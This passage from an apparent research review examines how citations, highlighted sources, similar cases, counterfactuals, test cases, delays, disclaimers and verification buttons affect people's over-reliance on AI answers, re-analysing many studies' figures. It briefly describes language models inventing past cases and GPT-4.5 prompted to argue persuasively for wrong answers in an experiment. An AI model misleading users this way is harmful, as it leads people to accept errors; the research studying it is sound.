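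Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The increase from none to one was significant, but the further increase with five was not. People pointed at a citation on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (about 10%), so most of the extra trust came from citations that nobody had inspected.

In the regression, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by only 0.13, which is barely more than its standard error. This gives little support to the abstract's claim that even random citations raised trust. The real uncertainty is larger than the standard error suggests, because the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent.

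The 0.27-point gap in trust between relevant and random citations is hard to explain, because the two looked identical until someone pointed at them. If the gap came only from the tenth of answers whose citations people checked, trust in those answers would have to differ by about 2.7 points. Checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so checked answers with relevant ones would have needed to average more than 10, the top of the scale. Distrust could have spread to later answers, but the supplement to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* reports no drop in trust after people checked a random citation. The gap may well be a chance difference between the groups.

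Ding and colleagues also report that people who checked citations gave lower trust ratings. They measured checking as pointing at a citation number, which revealed the source's address but not the page itself. People may have checked because they already had doubts, which fits the researchers' theory that checking is a sign of distrust. Making citations harder to check in order to protect trust would be a mistake, because the lower ratings may reflect healthy scepticism.

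A citation can work as a signal or as a way to check an answer. As a signal, it raises trust in every answer that has one, which helps only if the model's cited answers are right more often than its uncited ones. This effect on trust may explain why physicians in an experiment described earlier followed more advice, right or wrong, when it had a citation. Users can also use a citation to catch a particular wrong answer, but only if they read the source. A designer can make the signal more reliable by showing a citation only when the source supports the claim and leaving other claims visibly uncited.

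### Sources for factual and subjective questions

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system finds relevant passages and the model writes its answer from them. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested what to show alongside such answers. They had 21 crowd workers compare pairs of answers to 30 questions. One answer in each pair drew on relevant passages. The other drew on partly relevant passages or only on what the model had learned in training. Workers chose the answer they trusted more, then chose again after seeing one of three additions:

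- a list of supporting passages
- a link from each statement to its passage
- a note on how much of the topic the answer covered

People favoured the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons before the additions and in 165 after them. But the additions also included descriptions of the weaker answer's faults, such as that it had "no traceable origin". The result is therefore mainly evidence that people respond to an accurate warning, and it leaves open whether they would have found those faults from sources alone.

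Łajewska and Balog conclude that source attribution raised trust most, but only for factual or technical questions, and that people largely ignored it for subjective ones. Source lists did not stand out in their counts. Links from individual statements moved 27 of 100 choices from the weaker answer to the better one, compared with 23 for lists of passages and 19 for notes on coverage. The contrast between factual and subjective questions comes from workers' comments, such as "Sources are not needed for subjective questions." The researchers tested the source formats mostly on factual questions, so they did not measure that contrast. Six people also supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

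The conclusion is still plausible. A source can settle how many people live in Brazil but not which Marvel film is best. A designer could reasonably leave sources off a pure opinion but keep them for any facts the opinion is based on.

### Highlights in a passage

An earlier experiment, *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024), tested highlights on BERT, a small language model of a much older kind that answers a question by selecting words from a passage. The 136 participants each judged four right and four wrong answers, with the passage always in view. Some saw words highlighted by another person or by an algorithm that estimates which words influenced the model. Others saw a written explanation.

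One question was which title Genghis Khan received after his death. The correct title in the passage is Khagan, but BERT answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the algorithm highlighted nearby words such as "posthumously declared". These words make BERT's answer look relevant, while the correct title appears earlier in the same sentence but isn't highlighted.

The highlights and the written explanations came with different questions, so the two halves of the table aren't comparable.

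| What people saw | Correct judgments |
|---|---|
| Highlight questions: no highlights | 79.2% |
| Highlights from integrated gradients, an algorithm | 80.8% |
| Highlights from conservative LRP, another algorithm | 72.5% |
| Highlights by a person | 71.9% |
| Only the answer highlighted | 71.7% |
| Text questions: no explanation | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a person | 76.7% |
| Explanation by ChatGPT | 67.5% |
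| Extract from the passage | 67.5% |

None of these differences is statistically reliable (p = 0.28 for highlights and 0.33 for text). Across all groups, people accepted 95% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones.

Pafla and colleagues describe a dilemma in which a good explanation for a wrong answer leads people to accept the answer. Their evidence is that people who trusted the AI more made fewer correct judgments (a correlation of −0.38), as did people who found the explanations more helpful (−0.26). But the researchers acknowledge that anyone who trusted the AI heavily was bound to score badly, because half of the answers were wrong. Kim and colleagues' later experiment is better evidence that explanations increase agreement with wrong answers, because it varied whether the answers came with an explanation.

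Participants rated the highlights from integrated gradients least helpful but answered most accurately with them. Pafla and colleagues suspect that unhelpful highlights made people read the passage more closely. That may be true, but participants gave only two more correct answers out of 120 with these highlights than with none.

### Recent tests of highlights and passages

Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 test whether highlights or quoted passages help people catch errors. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) comes close to such a test, using a method called highlighted chain of thought. The model first rewrites the question and tags its key facts, then tags the phrases in its answer that use them. Software gives matching phrases the same colour, so a reader can trace tagged phrases in the answer back to the question.

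These colours cut the average time for checking an answer from 62 to 47 seconds. They helped people with limited time recognise right answers, but also tended to make people believe wrong ones. A matching colour shows that the answer mentions a fact from the question, but a reader may take it as proof that the model used the fact correctly. The method also made the models more accurate, typically by two or three percentage points, so users of such a product might see fewer errors but catch a smaller share of them.

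*Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which roughly 200 people saw a claim, a model's verdict and its stated certainty, and could click to reveal two evidence passages. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three people opened none. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, 61% never opened a link. Having the text one click away on the same page probably helped, although people who agree to check facts may also be more willing to read evidence.

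Explanations did not significantly change how much these participants relied on the model (p = 0.16), even though participants rated them as helpful. All the participants had access to the passages, so the experiment can't show how many more errors people caught because of the passages.

The order of the evidence may also matter. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) compares selecting a set of sentences that people can use to verify a claim with ranking sentences so that the most useful come first. With ranked sentences, people verified claims successfully 94% of the time and read 2.5 sentences on average, compared with 74% and 3.9 sentences for selected sets. The study measures success at checking directly, but it doesn't include links or highlights.

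A useful next experiment would show people the same right and wrong answers with a link, a quoted passage or a highlighted source, and count how many right and wrong answers they accept in each format. Until then, the best-supported choice for factual answers is to put the most relevant passage on the same screen, with enough of the surrounding text for readers to notice important details that the software didn't highlight.

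## Explaining with examples and test cases

A user can't look up online which team in a shop should handle a particular complaint. For decisions like this, a designer can show the user how the model handled other cases.

### Four kinds of example

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to route complaints. The billing team handles wrong charges, and the returns team handles returned goods and their refunds. A customer writes, "I sent the kettle back three weeks ago and still haven't had my money." The model wrongly sends this complaint to billing.

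An employee reviewing this decision could see a similar past case or a contrasting case, which is one that resembles the complaint but has a different answer. A counterfactual is the smallest change to the complaint that would alter the model's answer. A test case pairs an input with the output a correct system should give.

| Kind of example | What the employee might see | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
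| Similar past case | "I posted the shoes back in May and no refund has come." The model chose billing, and staff changed it to returns. | The model got a case like this one wrong |
| Contrasting case | "I sent the toaster back last week. Has it arrived?" The model chose returns, and staff agreed. | A complaint about returned goods went elsewhere, perhaps because it didn't mention money |
| Counterfactual | Without "and still haven't had my money", the model would have chosen returns. | The mention of money changed the answer |
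| Test case | "I returned a lamp and want my refund" should go to returns. The model chooses billing. | The model fails on a case with a known answer |

The model could instead have written that the customer is owed money and that payments are a billing matter. To reject that argument, the employee would have to find its flaw. With the shoe example, they only need to know who pays refunds and notice that the kettle is the same kind of case. *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for end users, describes this as checking a decision by analogy. The one drawback it lists is that similar examples don't highlight the features a user should compare.

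Examples can also mislead users. If the software shows only cases that the model got right, a model that misroutes half of all refund complaints will look reliable. A case that is only superficially similar to the user's is misleading too. For example, "I sent you three emails about the kettle and still haven't had a reply" shares most of its words with the complaint but has nothing to do with returns.

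A language model can also invent a past case, including a staff decision that nobody made. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (2023) calls an example "natural" only if it comes directly from the training data. A designer can similarly avoid invented cases by retrieving real records. Test inputs can be invented as long as their expected outputs are correct.

### Similar cases compared with highlighted features

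*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) compared examples with the more common feature-based explanations, which show how much each detail contributed to an AI's answer. The 26 participants were highly educated, and most had experience with machine learning. Half used details such as age and occupation to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from five options.

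Participants judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases again with an AI's answers while thinking aloud. For eight cases, bars or coloured words showed how much each feature contributed to the AI's answer. For the other eight, participants saw the two most similar cases from the AI's training data, each with the AI's answer and the correct one. The AI was right on 10 of the 16 cases.

The table shows how often participants were right. The figures for right and wrong AI answers come from adding up the counts in the paper.

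| Task and support | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income: no AI | 73% | 41% | 61% |
| Income: features | 86% | 18% | 61% |
| Income: examples | 91% | 38% | 71% |
| Profession: no AI | 68% | 47% | 60% |
| Profession: features | 89% | 23% | 64% |
| Profession: examples | 85% | 49% | 71% |

The income task had only two possible answers, so the table also shows overreliance directly. People accepted 82% of the AI's wrong answers with features and 62% with examples. Across both tasks, when the AI was right, people were right on 114 of 130 decisions with either type of explanation. When the AI was wrong, they were right on 34 of 78 decisions with examples and 16 of 78 with features. This gap of 23 percentage points is about three times its standard error if the decisions are independent. Examples therefore helped people reject wrong answers without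 making them less accurate when the AI was right.

Most of this advantage came from cases in which the examples exposed the AI's mistakes. In 23 of the 78 decisions where the AI was wrong, it had also been wrong on both similar cases. Participants had got 15 of these right alone, and got 20 right with the examples. In the other 55, the AI had been right on at least one of the similar cases. Participants had got 23 of these right alone, but got only 14 right with the AI and its examples. In these decisions, examples protected people from the AI's errors little better than features did.

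Whenever the AI got both similar cases wrong, it also got the case at hand wrong. If that held in a product, software could then withhold the AI's answer or send it to a person.

Some participants did more than count the AI's mistakes. One correctly rejected "teacher" because the biography resembled those of two professors, which also mentioned "sophisticated" art venues. Copying the correct answers from the most similar cases would have been only 60% to 63% accurate, so participants must have used some of their own judgment.

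Chen and colleagues call their numerical analysis exploratory, and thinking aloud probably made people study the examples more closely than usual. The study also didn't test the AI's answer without an explanation, so examples may be better than highlighted features but no better than the answer alone. Preferences were again a poor guide to performance, since 7 of the 11 people who preferred features had done better with examples.

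### Examples that show only successes

*Evaluating XAI* (van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues, 2021) compared explanations that used examples, explanations that used rules, and no explanation in two experiments with 45 people each. Participants without diabetes imagined that they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose an insulin dose before a meal. A fictional system advised a higher or lower dose than usual.

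A rule gave the threshold behind the advice, such as a temperature above which the system would have advised something else. The examples were two past situations, one where the same advice was correct and one where different advice was correct.

In the first experiment, which measured understanding, rules helped people identify which factor had determined the advice (p < 0.001), while examples helped no more than giving no explanation. Neither format reliably improved people's predictions of what the system would advise in new situations.

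In the second experiment, the advice was right two thirds of the time. Participants practised on 18 decisions with feedback, then made 30 more. Explanations based on rules and on examples both led people to follow the advice more often than no explanation did. The effect was clear for examples (p < 0.001) but marginal for rules (p = 0.049), and the analysis excluded one person in the rules group who had rarely followed the advice. Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups (p = 0.19).

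Van der Waa and colleagues measured how often people followed advice but did not separate right advice from wrong, so overreliance has to be inferred. People chose between only two doses, so if they followed 10 percentage points more of the advice and their accuracy stayed the same, they must have accepted 15 points more of the wrong advice and 7.5 points more of the right advice. However, accuracy may have risen a little, and groups of about 15 people are too small to detect a modest gain.

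The two studies' examples contained different information, which may explain why their results seem contradictory. Chen and colleagues' participants could see when the AI had failed on a similar case, while Van der Waa and colleagues' participants saw only advice that had proved correct. An experiment by Wang and Yin, as described by Chen and colleagues, also used only correctly classified examples and found no evidence that they improved decisions more than feature-based explanations did.

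This pattern suggests that similar cases help mainly when they can include the model's failures. But the experiments also differed in their tasks and participants, so a direct test would have to vary only whether the examples include failures. For now, a designer should select similar cases by a fixed rule and show the model's answer beside the correct one, even when the model was wrong.

These experiments all used classifiers or simulated decision aids, not language models. So did Buçinca and colleagues' study, which compared explanations that showed similar plates of food with explanations that listed ingredients.

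### Counterfactuals that language models write

A language model's counterfactual about its own answer may be false. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, tested seven models on three simple prediction tasks. One task was to predict whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. They first collected each model's answer for every possible combination of details, so they knew which changes would alter it.

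When the prompt asked for a counterfactual, the models' suggestions usually changed the answer but altered far more than necessary. To turn a cheaper house into an expensive one, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. That is true but useless, like telling the shop's employee that a completely different complaint would have gone to returns. When the prompt asked for the smallest change, the models often changed too little. On a task about people's incomes, the share of counterfactuals that changed the answer fell from 97% to 36%.

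Larger models may be better at writing counterfactuals that change their own answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on film reviews and pairs of sentences. With each doubling in model size, the share of counterfactuals that changed the model's answer rose by about 12 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance and general ability, but most of their models were already large.

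Kalyvas and colleagues also prompted the models to identify the most important evidence before editing it. The edits became smaller and more closely matched the words people marked as important, but they changed the answer less often. A counterfactual can therefore look more sensible to a reader while describing the model less accurately.

Software can check a counterfactual by submitting the edited complaint to the model in a new conversation, and show the counterfactual only if the answer changes. One trial may not be enough, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) therefore measures how often a behaviour occurs before and after an edit, and counts a claimed effect as true only if the rate changes by at least 50 percentage points.

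A counterfactual can correctly describe how a model behaves without showing whether its answer is right. The employee learns that the mention of money matters, but needs to know the shop's rules to recognise this as a mistake. People may also overestimate how well they can predict a model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted a model's answers to altered questions. Explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study didn't test counterfactual explanations, but its result is a reason for caution about them.

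### Test cases for generated code

Programmers can often say what a program should do with a particular input without reading its code. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) used this ability to help people judge code from GPT-3.5. Fifteen programmers each completed three tasks. Each task had five candidate programs, only one of which was correct, and participants could run the code.

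Each programmer used a different assistant for each task. The first showed all five programs without tests. The second began with two test cases that the model wrote, and the programmer marked each one right or wrong. The third showed only the test inputs, and the programmer supplied the outputs. The second and third assistants then removed any program that conflicted with the programmer's answers.

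| Assistant | Correct | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Judge the expected output | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supply the expected output | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

Judging test cases improved correctness significantly (p = 0.001), but the improvement from supplying outputs could be due to chance. The times did not differ reliably. The 84% and 64% figures are presumably estimates from the researchers' regression, since each assistant was used for only 15 tasks and neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of tasks.

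The tests gave programmers something concrete to reason about, but answering them correctly also removed one or two wrong programs from the choices. This raised the chance of guessing right from a fifth to at most a third, so luck alone can't explain the improvement, but having less code to check may have helped a good deal. In a separate simulation with a user who always judged tests correctly, a single test raised the accuracy of GPT-4's top suggestion from 67% to 82% on one set of problems, without anyone reading code. The experiment with programmers therefore supports the whole procedure, but can't show how much the test cases themselves improved people's judgment.

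Test cases can be wrong too. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the expected output accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had suggested it.

In another task, the program had to recognise two sequences of lowercase letters joined by an underscore. The model wrote a test that wrongly treated "Hello_world" as a match, and everyone who judged it rejected it. If someone had approved the test, the assistant would have removed the correct program. Letting users skip tests they are unsure about would reduce this risk.

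Looking at a program's output without knowing what to expect is a less reliable check. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites one study in which inspecting results by eye worked and another in which it made people overconfident in wrong results.

### How much of the case rests on analogy

The direct evidence that examples help people catch a language model's errors comes mainly from Fakhoury and colleagues' study of 15 programmers, which concerned test cases for short pieces of code. The studies by Mayne, Kalyvas and their colleagues tested language models but did not involve users. The argument for showing similar or contrasting cases beside a language model's answer rests largely on an analogy with classifiers, for which the results are mixed. Cau and Spano (2025) point out in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*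 that most research has focused on feature-based explanations, which is partly why this gap remains.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, taught people about kinds of input on which a language model often fails. This helped people anticipate the model's errors, but the study did not show that it made people and model together more accurate. People may find a general lesson about a model's weaknesses harder to apply than a failed case shown beside the current case, though the study didn't compare the two.

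The analogy between language models and classifiers is strongest when the language model sorts inputs into fixed categories. A shop that routes complaints has a fixed set of teams and thousands of past complaints with known answers, so it can retrieve similar cases and show where the model went wrong. The analogy is much weaker for open-ended requests. When someone asks for advice on a dispute with a landlord, the dispute may resemble many others but depend on one clause in the lease, and there may be no record of which earlier advice was right.

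## Choosing when explanations appear and prompting users to check

When no source or past case shows whether the model is right, users have to rely on their own judgment. How much they use it may depend on when they see the model's answer and reasons, and on whether anything prompts them to check.

### What a designer can delay or add

Suppose a tenant asks whether she can end her lease early, and the model overlooks a clause and wrongly answers that she can. To help her catch the error, a designer can change when the explanation appears, prompt her to check the answer, or do both.

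| Design | What the tenant sees | How it might help |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | The answer and the reasons together | She can compare the reasons with the lease straight away |
| Delay | The answer or the reasons after a pause | She may start thinking about the lease while she waits |
| On request | A button that reveals them | She reads them when she has a question in mind |
| After commitment | Nothing until she has entered her own answer | If the two answers differ, she knows that at least one is wrong |
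| Disclaimer | A sentence advising her to verify the answer | It may remind her to read the lease |
| Highlighted uncertainty | Colour on the words the model was least sure of | It may direct her to the doubtful claim |
| Verification button | A button that shows whether evidence supports the answer | Checking takes one click |

An interface can delay only the reasons, or it can delay the answer as well. If the tenant can already see that the answer is "yes", hiding the reasons doesn't make her form her own view, and she may never open them. If the answer is hidden too, she has to wait, ask for it or work on the question herself. The main experiments on timing differ in what they delay, which may explain their different results.

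### Delaying or hiding only the reasons

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, had 68 people decide whether to accept a model's answers to factual questions, such as whether Miami is on the American West Coast. One group saw the reasoning together with the answer, and another saw it after a brief delay that grew with the length of the text. A third group had to press a button to see it.

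Each person judged six responses, three with sound reasoning and three with flawed reasoning. Within each set of three, one ended with a sentence expressing certainty, one with a sentence expressing doubt, and one with neither.

| Condition | Accepted the answer | Trust in the information (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with the answer | 89% | 3.92 |
| Reasoning after a delay | 95% | 3.91 |
| Reasoning on request | 88% | 4.03 |
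| Sentence expressing certainty | 96% | 4.14 |
| No such sentence | 91% | 3.97 |
| Sentence expressing doubt | 84% | 3.75 |
| Sound reasoning | 94% | 4.09 |
| Flawed reasoning | 86% | 3.81 |

Timing made no significant difference to any measure, while the certainty sentence and the soundness of the reasoning did. But this is weak evidence that timing doesn't matter. Each timing group had only 22 or 23 people, whereas everyone saw every combination of certainty and soundness, which makes those comparisons much more precise. The 7-point gap in acceptance between the delayed and on-request groups has a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +16 points. The experiment had at best an even chance of detecting a timing effect on trust as large as the 0.39-point difference between expressing certainty and expressing doubt. Sun and colleagues also don't report how often the on-request group opened the reasoning.

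The experiment can't show whether people catch wrong answers, because the flawed reasoning accompanied correct ones. In the published example, the flawed version places Miami in California, then on the Atlantic, and reaches the correct answer that the city isn't on the West Coast. By lowering acceptance of correct answers by 8 points, flawed reasoning increased underreliance. The drop suggests that people read at least some of the reasoning, and several wrote that a mismatch between reasoning and answer had made them wary. That is a sensible reaction outside an experiment, where faulty reasoning is more likely to come with a wrong answer.

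Sun and colleagues also write that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning, but their study had no answer-only condition for comparison. Some participants asked for a short summary with the full reasoning one click away, and the researchers recommend that design. A summary should be easier to read than a long trace, but they didn't test whether the design helps people judge answers.

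### Making people think before they see the answer

Doctors sometimes use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a hasty diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such devices, which they call cognitive forcing functions, on people using a simulated AI. The experiment predates ChatGPT.

For each photograph of a meal, the 199 participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replaced it with one lower in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. The AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. It suggested four replacements and explained each by estimating how much it would cut carbohydrates and how similar it would taste.

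Some participants saw the suggestion and explanation at once, either alone or with the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs withheld both:

- a button revealed them on request
- people made a decision alone, then saw them and could change their minds
- people waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image

| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
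|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points (p = 0.003). Some overreliance remained, since people without any AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so there is no clear reason to impose a 30-second wait when a button might work as well.

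Overall accuracy barely changed, because the forcing designs raised it by 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong but lowered it by about 5 points on the rest. The averages imply that, when the AI was right, people found the right ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion at once and about 67% of the time with the forcing designs. That 5-point loss could be chance. If it is real, and people behaved the same way with a better AI, the forcing designs would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

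The same estimates suggest that people became more selective. The difference between how often they were right when the AI was right and how often they followed it when it was wrong grew from about 8 percentage points to 19. A designer who mainly wants to keep users from accepting the AI's errors could reasonably choose a forcing design, even though it leaves overall accuracy unchanged.

### Whether people dislike being made to think

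According to the abstract of *To Trust or to Think*, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings only partly support this.

| Rating (1–5) | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| The system was complex | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| The task was difficult | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| I trust the AI's suggestions | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| I would like to use this system often | 3.78 | 3.62 |

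Only the difference in complexity was significant. The other evidence for a trade-off is correlational. People who liked and trusted a system more did worse when the AI was wrong. But people who trust an AI follow more of its mistakes whatever the design, so these correlations could appear even if everyone liked the designs equally.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into two halves by how much they enjoy effortful thinking. Those who enjoy it more reported less trust in the AI with the forcing designs (3.56, compared with 3.89) and were less keen to use them (3.44, compared with 3.75). The other half showed no significant drop in either rating. Complaints about a forcing design may therefore come from people who enjoy effortful thinking, which a designer might not expect.

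The researchers conclude that forcing designs mostly benefit people who enjoy thinking and could therefore widen the gap between users, but the evidence for this is weak. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who found the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29% in the half who enjoy thinking more and from 9% to 26% in the other half. On the harder test of also choosing the best replacement, the share rose from 2% to 11% in the first half and from 3% to about 6% in the second. Only the first half's gain on this test was statistically significant, but the difference between the two halves' gains was not.

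Buçinca and colleagues suggest limiting the annoyance by using forcing designs only where they are likely to improve the decision, for instance when the AI's confidence is low. This works only if the AI's confidence predicts its errors well.

### Disclaimers, highlighted doubt and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2025) compared three ways of making people more careful with a language model. The 400 participants answered two hard questions from the law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw advice based on GPT-4o's output and answered again. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was good or bad.

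One group saw the ordinary advice. Another saw the same advice followed by a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw the advice with low-probability words in colour, red for those to which GPT-4o had given a probability below about 37% and pink for those below about 61%. The last group saw advice that supported an answer without stating it. For the jars, the advice stopped before the final calculation, so people had to do it themselves.

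The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the person's own answer. For the law questions, following the advice means switching to the advised answer. For the jars, it means moving the estimate any distance towards the advice. Advice about the jars counts as good if following it would have improved the estimate.

| What people saw | Law: followed good advice | Law: followed bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: followed bad advice |
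|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Highlighted uncertainty | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

On the law questions, highlighting and withholding the answer both clearly reduced overreliance. People also followed less of the good advice, by 14 points with highlighting and 8 with withholding, although these drops could be due to chance. On the jar task, withholding the answer reduced the use of bad advice by 28 points and of good advice by 24, so people mostly used the advice less whether it was good or bad. Some may have decided that the sum wasn't worth doing, which fits the idea that people check only when it seems worth the effort.

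If people count as following the advice only when they move more than halfway towards it, withholding the answer reduced the use of good advice by more, from 80% to 45%. The paper gives p = 0.17 for this drop, which is probably a misprint, because the smaller drop from 91% to 67% has p < 0.001.

If the model were right in 90% of such disagreements, withholding its answer on the law questions would do more good than harm only if following a wrong answer were more than about four times as harmful as ignoring a right one. The ratio would have to be about seven for highlighting and nearly eight for withholding the answer on the jars.

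The disclaimer looks better, because people who saw it followed less of the bad law advice and slightly more of the good. Bo and colleagues conclude that it was the only intervention to make reliance more appropriate, because the ratio of good to bad advice followed was significantly higher than with ordinary advice (p = 0.04). The 5-point rise in good advice followed was not significant by itself.

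A disclaimer may not work this well. The p-values appear to be one-sided, since two identical shares in the results have p = 0.5. The two-sided value here would then be about 0.08. The researchers also tested this ratio once on the law questions and at three thresholds on the jars for each of three interventions, and only one of the 12 tests was significant. Everyone answered the same two law questions, so the result may not hold for other questions. Final accuracy on those two didn't differ significantly between groups. Participants saw the disclaimer only four times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore one that appears under every answer.

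Every group had answered alone first, which is one of Buçinca's forcing designs. Yet when bad advice disagreed with their first answer, people given ordinary advice switched to the wrong answer 56% of the time. Answering first gives limited protection when the question is hard, and only 36% of first answers to the law questions were correct.

Participants rated the advice as less helpful with each of the three interventions than with none. Only highlighting also made them rate it as less accurate and say it gave them less confidence. They spent more time on the advice when it was highlighted, and the most when the answer was withheld. On the jars, withholding the answer nearly doubled the time they spent on the advice relative to their first attempt. Of the three, a disclaimer burdens users the least, but its benefit is the least certain.

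### Verification buttons

A disclaimer advises people to check, while a verification button does part of the checking for them. Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar ran an experiment on such buttons, described in the Penn State news article *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026).

The 477 participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each sent it one question from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants who received replies in a more conversational style found the false information more credible.

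Participants also saw one of four versions of the page. One had a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Another had a button that showed whether evidence backed the answer, and people had to press it before continuing. A third had the same button, but pressing it was optional. The last had neither a warning nor a button.

The icon alone did not make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and nearly half of those given the choice did so. That is more than the share who opened a link in Kim and colleagues' experiment, but it still leaves more than half of users unprotected.

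As with citations, people who choose to check may already doubt the answer. The compulsory button avoids this problem, but McVerry doesn't report its effect separately or give any effect sizes.

Because every answer in the experiment was false, we can't tell whether users judged answers better or just became more suspicious in general. A fair test would include correct answers and allow for mistakes in the check, since a false confirmation could make users more confident in a wrong answer.

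A designer who adds a button should therefore measure how many users press it and what they decide afterwards. A compulsory check may be worth the interruption for a rare and serious question, such as whether to stop a treatment. If users had to check every message in a long conversation, they would probably start pressing the button without reading the result.

### Learning an assistant's reliability over time

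Most of these experiments treat each answer separately, but people use the same assistant repeatedly and might learn how far to trust it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments.

Participants answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. In one, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and participants had to decide whether it reaches half of its day-10 size on day 5 or day 9 (the answer is day 9). Participants then discussed five of the questions, one at a time, with an adviser and could change their answers after each conversation.

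In the first three experiments, the researchers prompted GPT-4.5 to act as an assistant and argue for an assigned answer. For the first four conversations, a helpful assistant always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. In the fifth, the assistant always argued against the participant's own answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

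| Experiment and feedback | Persuaded after a helpful record | Persuaded after an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| First: told the right answers | 95% | 61% |
| Second: not told | 90% | 89% |
| Third: told the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Third: not told | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the right answers relied much less on an assistant that had been wrong. Without this feedback, an assistant that had given four wrong answers was about as persuasive as one that had given four right answers, and the 10-point difference in the last row could be due to chance. The third experiment is the strongest because the researchers randomly assigned 420 people to get feedback or not. Its rates were lower because the fifth question was one that the participant had answered correctly and very confidently, while in the first two experiments it was one they had been unsure about.

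Unlike Shaw and Nave, Jones and colleagues offered no payment for accuracy, so their results show that feedback can change reliance without it.

### What feedback teaches people

People learned from the feedback how reliable the assistant had been, but not how to recognise a wrong answer. In the third experiment, the assistant always argued for a wrong answer in the fifth conversation. When its earlier record was helpful, it persuaded 67% of people who had received feedback and 38% of those who hadn't, so truthful feedback about a good record made people easier to mislead.

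Feedback lowers overreliance on an assistant that is often wrong, but can raise it when the assistant is right most of the time. Users then see mostly good results, come to trust the assistant more, and may accept its next error more readily.

People could sometimes tell right answers from wrong ones without feedback. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant sometimes disagreed with people on questions they had been confident about. Among those who received no feedback, it persuaded 81% when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. When it gave only a one-line hint without reasons, it persuaded 25% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. The conversation apparently gave people something to check against what they knew.

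In an analysis across all four experiments, the AI was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong for people who were 90% confident in their own answer. For people who were 50% confident, the difference was about 1 point. People often consult an assistant because they are unsure, which is when discussing a question with it helps them least to notice an error.

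People who resisted a false claim also didn't become more suspicious of the assistant later. Without confirmation that they had been right, they were just as ready to follow it in the fifth conversation. In the first experiment, where people did get feedback, they rated the unhelpful assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but it still persuaded 61% of them on the final question.

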